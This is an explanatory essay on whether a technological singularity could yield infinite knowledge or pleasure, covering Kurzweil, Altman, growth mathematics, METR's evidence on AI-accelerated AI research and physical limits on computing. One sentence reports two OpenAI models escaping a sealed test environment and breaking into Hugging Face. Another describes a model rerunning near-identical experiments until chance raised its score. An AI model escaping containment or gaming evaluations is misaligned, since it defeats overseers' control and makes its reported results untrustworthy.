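# Could a technological singularity bring near-infinite knowledge or pleasure?

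## What is claimed, and what "infinite" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives progress so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. The usual explanation is that AI systems will take over designing AI systems, so each improvement speeds up the next. Some futurists describe the result as unlimited knowledge or happiness, or so much of either that a limit would no longer matter. Earlier writers reserved such terms for God or heaven. These descriptions conflate several ideas, and the best-known futurist to use them makes a more careful claim than the phrase "infinite knowledge" suggests.

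### The claims of Kurzweil and Altman

The phrase "infinite knowledge" appears in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He wrote that evolution moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and that monotheistic religions ascribe the same qualities to God without limitation: "infinite knowledge, infinite intelligence, infinite beauty, infinite creativity, infinite love". In the next sentence, he added that even evolution's accelerating growth "never achieves an infinite level", though it "certainly moves rapidly in that direction". He had written almost the same thing in 2001 in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

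In the book's epilogue, Kurzweil says more bluntly that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". He estimates that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second (a 1 followed by 90 zeros), or perhaps 10¹²⁰ on some theories, and he calls both figures "decidedly finite". He adds that an intelligence of that size "may appear infinite for all practical purposes" to present-day humans. He allows one speculative exception. If a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence could eventually exceed any given finite level.

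A year later the writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of growth curves. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that his metaphor came from the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that an outside observer cannot easily see past, and not from the point of infinite density that theory places at the centre. "So discussions of infinity are not relevant," he wrote. His forecasts are accordingly finite multiples. In 2005 he expected machine intelligence in the 2040s to be billions of times more capable than biological intelligence. The publisher's summary of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives the figure for 2045 as a millionfold.

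Kurzweil holds that the purpose of life is "to create and appreciate ever-greater knowledge", and he does not include pleasure among the divine attributes he names. Getting from his forecasts to unlimited happiness therefore requires further premises about what minds can feel and what makes a life good.

Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, concludes that Kurzweil's picture derives from theology and only looks like a deduction from trends. Wiley compares Kurzweil's six "epochs" of evolution, which end with a universe that "wakes up", with six stages described by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard's stages end in a cosmic consciousness that he named the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler later used the same name in a theory of infinite computation. The close resemblance between Kurzweil's and Teilhard's stages is relevant to where the idea came from,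 but a forecast with religious origins can still be right, so it has to be judged by its premises.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses "singularity" for a milder prospect. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, and the use of AI in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He came closest to promising something without limits when he wrote that, given abundant intelligence, energy and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else", though being able to have any one thing is far less than having everything at once.

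Altman has wavered on whether the singularity has begun. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. By December he had moved back to "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He also wanted limits on how far and how fast AI systems may improve themselves, because people may be unable to control what they cannot understand. His predictions included nanobots, a space elevator, the end of the common cold and a much better quality of life. These would change the world a great deal, but none of them involves an infinite amount of anything.

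### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" has been used loosely from the start. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued for a specific mechanism. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, then combined this mechanism with the idea of a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge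 (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

Writers still mean different things by the word. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. A glossary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, links these with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. None of the schools requires any quantity to become infinite. For the present question, it is more useful to separate the following senses:

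- **An unforeseeable future.** Change becomes so fast or so deep that people beforehand cannot predict life afterwards. This describes the limits of the forecaster's knowledge, and a modest change could produce it if it were strange enough.
- **An intelligence explosion.** Machines improve the machines that follow them, and machine intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. The rise may stop at any height.
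- **A mathematical singularity.** Some quantity becomes infinite at a definite moment. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity in this strict way, as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time".

Exponential growth, which Kurzweil and Altman both invoke, never produces a mathematical singularity. A quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year. The expression 1/(10 − *t*), by contrast, passes every finite value before the time *t* reaches 10. Kurzweil blurs this difference in his epilogue. He imagines an intelligence that spreads through other universes and eventually exceeds any finite level, and he adds that mathematicians can say exactly the same of singularities. But at a singularity the quantity passes every level before a fixed time, whereas the intelligence he imagines might take forever to do so.

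Hutter, a computer scientist, also asks which quantity explodes. If computers become faster without limit, there is a speed explosion by definition, but it does not follow that anyone would observe an intelligence explosion. Minds running on those computers would speed up along with their surroundings and might notice nothing. People watching from outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise to an outsider. So even if someone could build infinite computing power, that would not settle whether anything had become infinitely intelligent.

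The outcome of many disputes depends on which sense of "singularity" is used. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that current AI fails Vinge's definition, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and improve themselves repeatedly. They point out that a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and that people start each new round of training. The fixed parameters are a weak objection to Good's argument, in which a machine builds a successor and doesn't need to alter itself. The human role in starting and steering the work is a stronger objection, because Good's cycle of machines building better machines can sustain itself only when machines can do that part too.

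Philosophers have also used the looseness of the term to pose a trilemma, in which "singularity" is literal, metaphorical or nonsensical. Taken literally, a singularity is probably an artefact of an equation. For example, a simple formula for water circling a drain sets the speed equal to a constant divided by the distance from the centre, which makes the speed at the centre infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the formula must be incomplete. Taken metaphorically, as a vast technological upheaval, the singularity rests on trend curves such as the number of transistors on a chip, and the data do not show whether those curves will continue or level off. If the word has neither sense, then it is meaningless to say that a singularity is near or to advise people to prepare for one. These philosophers conclude that people should stop using the concept.

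That goes too far, because every forecast goes beyond its data, and a forecaster can still argue that one continuation is more probable than another. Nor is a claim nonsense if the people making it say plainly which sense they mean. The trilemma does seriously weaken the literal reading. Hutter agrees that physics probably forbids a strict singularity, but replies that converting the whole Earth into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to one. This is a coherent forecast of enormous change, but it doesn't support claims of infinite knowledge or pleasure, because no finite amount approximates an infinite one.

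### Actual, potential and "near" infinity

In everyday English, "infinite" often just means immense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) separates this loose use from two strict ones: having no limit or end, as theologians say of God, and having a size that no finite number measures. Kurzweil's list of divine attributes uses the theological sense, but his phrase "infinite for all practical purposes" uses the loose one.

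The most important distinction here is Aristotle's, between potential and actual infinity. A potential infinity is finite at every stage but can grow past any limit. For example, one can keep halving a line without end, but after any number of cuts there are only finitely many pieces. An actual infinity is complete, with all its infinitely many parts there at once. A mind that learns one new fact a day for ever has potentially infinite knowledge, but it knows only finitely many facts on any given day. To have actually infinite knowledge, it would have to know infinitely many facts at one time. Kurzweil makes a related distinction about death. He predicts that people after the singularity will live as long as they want, which he notes is "subtly different" from living for ever.

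A potential infinity doesn't require a singularity, because steady growth eventually passes every level if it continues forever. But growth can also continue forever and stay below a fixed limit if its steps shrink quickly enough. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 rises at every step and never reaches 1. Similarly, if a civilisation made discoveries every day for eternity, each half as valuable as the last, their total value would stay below a fixed limit.

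"Near-infinite" has no strict meaning. Removing every number up to a googol (10¹⁰⁰) from the counting numbers leaves a set as large as the original, because 1 can be paired with a googol plus 1, 2 with a googol plus 2, and so on, with no number left over on either side. The same is true of removing every number up to 3, so a googol is no nearer to infinity than 3 is. Nor is the number in Kurzweil's 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Evolution may well move towards bigger numbers without getting any closer to infinity.

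A supply can reasonably be called infinite for practical purposes when it exceeds a limited need, as a lake does for a thirsty person. It is unclear whether the need for knowledge and happiness is limited in this way. If more of them is always better by a worthwhile amount, no finite supply is as good as an infinite one.

### Knowledge, pleasure, wellbeing and utility

Computing power is valuable only for what it produces. "Information is not knowledge," as Kurzweil puts it, since intelligence works by finding the patterns that matter and discarding the rest. Hutter's extreme example is a library containing every possible book, which has zero information content. For every true book it holds others that contradict it, and a reader couldn't tell from the library alone which to believe. Infinite knowledge also differs from omniscience, which means knowing every truth. A mind could know infinitely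 many truths about even numbers and nothing about odd ones.

Pleasure is experience that feels good. The amount can grow because the feeling is stronger, lasts longer, or is shared by more minds. Only a conscious being can feel it. Kurzweil expects people to accept that machines are conscious, but he concedes that no objective test could prove that they are. People who work on AI have not settled the question. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI says that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon.

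Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one living it. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Others add the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as friendship and achievement. On those views, a life of boundless pleasure could still go badly. Economic figures don't measure wellbeing either. Altman suggested in December 2026 that GDP may fall while quality of life rises.

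Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how good they are or how strongly someone prefers them. It need not grow as fast as the other quantities. If utility is bounded, it can keep rising with each added year of happiness without ever passing a fixed limit, like the sequence of fractions above, so an infinite amount of pleasure would have finite utility.

### The claim as a chain

The full claim is that self-improving machines would increase computing power, that more computing power would bring more knowledge and pleasure, and that these would create more value. A literally infinite result requires these steps to hold without limit. An enormous but finite result only requires them to hold for long enough, so evidence that refutes the literal claim may not refute the looser one. The claim about pleasure also depends on machines being able to feel, which the claim about knowledge does not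 obviously require.

| Step | What it assumes | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement feeds on itself | Machines keep designing better machines, and the gains do not dwindle | How self-improvement could reach infinity in finite time |
| Computing power grows without bound | Matter, energy and time never run out, or unusual physics offers a way round | Physical limits on computing and memory; Proposals for infinite computation |
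| Computing becomes knowledge | No truth lies beyond a powerful enough mind, and more intelligence keeps producing discoveries | What logic prevents any mind from knowing; How far more intelligence produces more knowledge |
| Computing becomes pleasure | Digital minds can feel, and either the intensity of their pleasure has no ceiling or a longer life always adds more | How intense one mind's pleasure could be; Whether an endless life would keep getting better |
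| The amounts add up | The wellbeing of many minds sums to a total with no upper limit | How much wellbeing many minds could add up to |
| The total is unlimited value | Utility has no ceiling, and choices between infinite prospects still make sense | Decisions when utility is unbounded or infinite |

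## How self-improvement could reach infinity in finite time

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because its percentage rate stays the same. A quantity can become infinite by a definite date only if its percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. Growth seems to work this way in Good's argument, since better machines would design still better machines sooner. Whether this leads to infinity or only to very fast growth depends on how strong the feedback is.

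### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let *x* be the level of machine intelligence on some scale, and suppose that the speed at which it grows depends on the level it has reached:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*¹⁺ᵉ

Here *k* is a positive constant and *e* measures how strongly improvement feeds on itself (it is not the constant 2.718). Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* · *x*ᵉ. If *e* is zero, the growth rate never changes and *x* grows exponentially. If *e* is above zero, the growth rate rises with *x*. Integrating from a starting level *x*₀ then gives

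*x* = 1 / (*x*₀⁻ᵉ − *e* · *k* · *t*)^(1/*e*)

The bracket shrinks as time passes, and it reaches zero at

*t* = 1 / (*e* · *k* · *x*₀ᵉ)

Before that moment, *x* passes every finite level. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

In the formula for the date, *k* · *x*₀ᵉ is the growth rate at the start, so growth that begins at 2% a year with *e* = 1 becomes infinite after 1/0.02 = 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on. Steady growth of 2% would multiply *x* by only about 2.7 over the same 50 years.

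As long as *e* is positive, weaker feedback only delays the infinity. It arrives after 500 years if *e* = 0.1 and after 50,000 years if *e* = 0.001, but never if *e* = 0. No one could measure *e* precisely enough to tell 0.001 from zero, so evidence about growth today cannot settle whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time. If *e* is negative, the growth rate falls as *x* rises, but *x* still eventually passes any given level, which makes it a potential infinity in Aristotle's sense.

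Hyperbolic growth is the most common model of an intelligence explosion, according to the philosopher David Thorstad. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives figures for a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that version, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, so all growth beyond the first thousandfold happens in about three days. If intelligence instead doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

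### Yudkowsky's series

Hutter quotes a short 1996 argument by Yudkowsky for such a curve. Computing speed had been doubling after every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do the research, faster computers make the researchers faster too. Two years after the machines match humans, their speed doubles. They then do two years' work in one year, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the speed is infinite.

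These doublings lie exactly on the curve 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the machines matched humans. This is the equation above with *e* = 1 and initial growth of 25% a year. The machines, however, experience every doubling as taking two years, so growth is exponential in their time and reaches infinity only in outside calendar time.

The later steps are hard to believe. For the 51st doubling, the machines would have about 56 nanoseconds to design a computer twice as fast as the last one, build it and start running on it. Light travels 17 metres in that time, so no part could come from farther away. Speed would by then have risen about a quadrillionfold (10¹⁵), so the change would be enormous even if the series failed here.

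The series also depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work. If each takes 50% more work than the one before, each doubling still takes a quarter less time than the last, because the researchers are twice as fast each time. Their speed then reaches infinity after 8 years instead of 4. But if the work doubles each time, it cancels the gain in speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. Speed therefore reaches infinity in finite time if the work per doubling rises by a constant factor of less than two, but not if the factor is two or more.

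Shrinking intervals do not guarantee infinite progress in finite time. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess starts from Kurzweil's estimate that the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil expected the next such batch to take fourteen years and the one after it seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, and after about 27 years he reaches a century of progress in eight hours. He calls this absurd and blames exponential growth, but intervals that keep halving imply hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, with the pace of progress doubling every ten years, the batches would take about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years. These intervals also shrink, but their sum eventually exceeds any fixed total. Kurzweil's first two numbers roughly fit either curve.

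### When economic models reach infinity

Economists have also asked whether total economic output could become infinite in finite time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite by a definite date.

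In models of this kind, research effort and existing ideas produce new ideas. If a fixed number of people do all the research, ideas become infinite in finite time only when 10% more existing ideas make new ones arrive more than 10% faster. That is a very strong condition. Machines can weaken it by closing a loop in which ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Such a loop reaches infinity if

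σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

In making goods, σ and α measure how strongly ideas and machines, respectively, raise output. In research, β and φ do the same for machines and existing ideas. The first fraction is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when ideas rise by 1%, and the second is the percentage by which ideas eventually rise when the stock of machines rises by 1%. If the product of the two fractions is above 1, each round of the loop brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

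Suppose α is one third, roughly capital's traditional share of income, and σ is 1. The first fraction is then 1.5, so the second must exceed two thirds. If old ideas neither help nor hinder new research (φ = 0), machines' weight in research must be more than two thirds. If each discovery makes the next so much harder that φ is −0.5 or below, even fully automated research is not enough. But if machines also make all the goods, α is 1 and the first fraction has no upper limit, so any contribution by machines to research is enough.

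So fairly ordinary equations can give infinite output by a finite date once machines do all the work. But the equations leave out land, energy and atoms, and an economy that needed a fixed amount of any of these for each unit of output would stop growing before that date.

### Infinities fitted to history

Hyperbolic curves fit some long stretches of history well. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reported in *Science* that world population over the previous two thousand years was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Their paper was titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, after the day on which the formula gives infinitely many people. That day has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The formula had failed long before then. It gives more than 26 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer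 than 8 billion.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a related curve, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The median date at which the model reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could end in an explosion or a collapse. He did not expect infinite output. Growth in world output has slowed since the 1960s.

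If a formula fitted to past growth reaches infinity on a certain date, the formula must fail by then. Von Foerster's curve suited a world in which more people meant more inventions, more inventions meant more food, and more food meant more people. That cycle broke when people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, which the formula didn't account for. Bess compares accelerating progress to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and the number doubles many times over. The doubling rule describes the reaction well until shortly before it stops, either because the fuel runs out or because the explosion blows the fuel apart.

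Data on AI raise the same difficulty. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. The best predictor for three of the measures was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older ones. But several accelerating curves did about as well on particular measures, and the group could not determine a growth rate. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure best. If a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines fit the same few years almost equally well, the fit cannot show whether capability is heading toward infinity.

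### Ideas get harder to find

The main economic objection is that research runs into diminishing returns. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Thorstad also cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because companies put eighteen times as much effort into them.

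The eighteenfold fall is too slow to prevent an intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's series. It was spread over some 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. The series still reaches infinity in finite time as long as that increase stays below 100%. At 14%, it takes about 4.7 years instead of 4. The chip figures therefore support the idea that research gets harder, but they don't show that it gets harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

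Evidence from the wider economy is less favourable to an explosion. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. Economic productivity has grown by less than 2% a year, so it takes more than 35 years to double. By then, each further gain needs over six times the research effort. If research effort grew only in step with productivity, progress would slow. It is uncertain which pattern AI research will follow. It may resemble chip design for a while and the wider economy later, once researchers have used up the easy improvements.

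Thorstad's broader criticism is that although periods of rapid growth are common, growth that stays exponential or hyperbolic while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Doubling every two years for fifty years is a 33-millionfold increase, and he also asks in what sense AI could have become 33 million times more intelligent.

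Thorstad wrote before anyone had measured AI substantially speeding up AI research, and a few years of faster progress no longer look extraordinary. His argument about sustained growth still holds, and it is strongest against the literal claim of infinity, because anyone making that claim has to show that the feedback survives infinitely many doublings, rather than the ten or so needed for a thousandfold rise.

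### Slow tasks hold back fast ones

Yudkowsky's series also requires every part of the research to speed up together. If 5% of the time spent on each improvement goes to something machines cannot speed up, such as waiting for a factory to make chips, the whole process can never run more than 20 times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

If every doubling includes a fixed delay, however short, speed can't reach infinity in finite time. For example, if each doubling needs at least a week for making and installing hardware, infinitely many doublings would take infinitely many weeks, and growth would settle down to one doubling a week. Unless something else stops the doublings, 52 of them in a year would still multiply speed by about 4.5 quadrillion.

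Other bottlenecks would matter much sooner. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models an economy as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so that the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. They fit the model to American economic history and let machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth accelerates, but by 2060 output is only about a fifth higher than it would otherwise be. The forecast depends on automation spreading at roughly its past pace. If machines could soon do every task, including the physical ones, no human weak links would remain, though slow machines and slow experiments could still limit growth.

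In AI research the most likely bottleneck is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent evidence already rules out the strongest version of this objection. Extra research labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress at one leading company, without a matching acceleration in computing power. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only in very large training runs, which faster thinking cannot make cheaper.

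### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The evidence that Davidson discusses comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mainly an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

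Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case, or why METR sees no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

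Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

- Capability comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be doing so at two to three times the old rate.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.
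- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the gain needed today to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Code output gives a lower bound. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, infers that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. If Cotra's estimate is right, ten times the labour now makes progress about twice as fast. That is a large effect, but much of the gain in labour does not translate into faster progress.

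AI systems are much weaker at coming up with the ideas themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, and reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not fully match it. This was one task, and models are improving quickly, but a self-sustaining explosion would require AI systems that can invent new methods.

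METR's own tests of judgement support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results are compatible with a twofold speed-up, because a model can write code and run experiments for a researcher who chooses what to try.

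The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original chart, the horizons of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

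The trend is more certain than the figures for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

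Horizons in real work are much shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

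### What the rates can show about a limit

If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Very different futures are consistent with that. The table shows further progress from October 2026, measured in years at the old pace. The pace changes in steps to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What happens next | By October 2027 | By October 2029 |
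|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at twice the old one | 2 | 6 |
| The pace doubles every calendar year | 4 | 28 |
| The pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress | Infinite | – |

The last row is Yudkowsky's series, with steps of six months, three months, six weeks and so on. One observed doubling of the pace is not enough to distinguish these futures, and even the size of that increase is uncertain, since METR's range is 1.1 to 2.9.

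Davidson identifies three links that would decide between them. More capable AI must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more effective research, and that research must produce more capable AI. The METR report persuaded him that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He became only somewhat more confident about the other two, and he thinks that whether progress would accelerate after full automation "could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Measurements can strengthen or weaken the case for an explosion over the next few doublings, but they cannot show that the links will hold at every level, as a singularity requires, because no one has reached the higher levels.

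A model's time horizon could also become infinite without any of its abilities becoming infinite. As tasks get longer, success may depend less on their length and more on whether the model notices and repairs its mistakes. A model that repaired them reliably enough might succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite by definition, although it would run at a finite speed, know finitely many things and fail up to half the time.

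Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that the scale is uneven even at ordinary lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An accelerating horizon could therefore mean that AI systems have reached a stretch of the scale where longer tasks are only a little harder, even if their ability is improving no faster than before.

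## Physical limits on computing and memory

The equations that predict infinite machine intelligence leave out matter, energy and distance, which limit every real computer. Hutter distinguishes two ways computing power could explode. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until they reach the best design physics allows, which he calls computronium. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers until they have used everything within reach. Computing power can grow without bound only if at least one of these explosions can continue forever.

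### How much information fits in a space

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981. If a sphere has radius *R* and contains total energy *E*, including the energy of its mass, the information *I* inside it obeys

*I* ≤ 2π*RE*/*ħc*

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. The formula gives *I* in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so dividing by ln 2 converts the result into bits.

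To store information, the contents of a region of space must be able to take many distinguishable states. Fitting more such states into the same space requires finer detail, which means shorter waves, and shorter waves carry more energy. Energy has gravity, so adding enough of it turns the region into a black hole. A region can therefore hold at most as much information as a black hole of the same size, and that limit depends on the region's surface area rather than its volume. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times the volume but only four times the maximum memory.

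*What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) reports that Bekenstein's bound has survived many attempts to find a counterexample, and that a version of it holds in every quantum field theory consistent with relativity. The argument about black holes is less secure because physicists still lack a complete quantum theory of gravity. Theorists have described exotic states that pack infinite information into a finite volume, but these appear to collapse into black holes before any of it can get out. If space is continuous, a particle's position might have infinitely many decimal places, but noise would make all but a finite number of them unreadable.

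Finite memory limits a machine even if it runs forever. With *N* bits, it has at most 2ᴺ different states, so it must eventually return to one it has already been in. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it then repeats the same cycle endlessly.

### How fast a computer can run

Each step of a computation changes a physical system from one state into a clearly distinguishable one. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest level needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds for such a change. It can therefore make at most 2*E*/π*ħ* changes per second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule. A system with more energy can change faster because quantum states change by oscillating, at a frequency that rises with energy.

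Adding processors does not raise this total. If a thousand processors share the same energy equally, each runs a thousand times more slowly than one processor using all of it. The theorem follows from quantum mechanics, so a machine that broke it would show that quantum mechanics is wrong. Using it as a speed limit for computers also assumes that every useful step is a change to a state fully distinguishable from the one before.

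### What it costs to erase a bit

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The laws that govern particles preserve information, so an erased bit must move either to another part of the memory or into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, compares this with about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switching operation in a computer of the late 2010s. Conventional chips therefore had room to become a few thousand times more efficient.

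The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses nothing, because doing it again restores the original. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations are enough for any computation, so in principle a computer need not give off heat. In practice, real computers make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means discarding the record of what went wrong, which uses energy. A computer that has to correct errors at a fixed temperature therefore cannot run for ever on a finite supply of energy.

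Landauer's limit gives another argument against infinite memory. A device that sorts fast molecules from slow ones could extract useful energy from lukewarm gas, but it has to record what it observes, and clearing its memory uses at least as much energy as the sorting yields. With infinite memory, the device would never have to clear anything and could run a perpetual motion machine.

### The one-kilogram computer

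Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast physical limits would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to run. By *E* = *mc*², its mass is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

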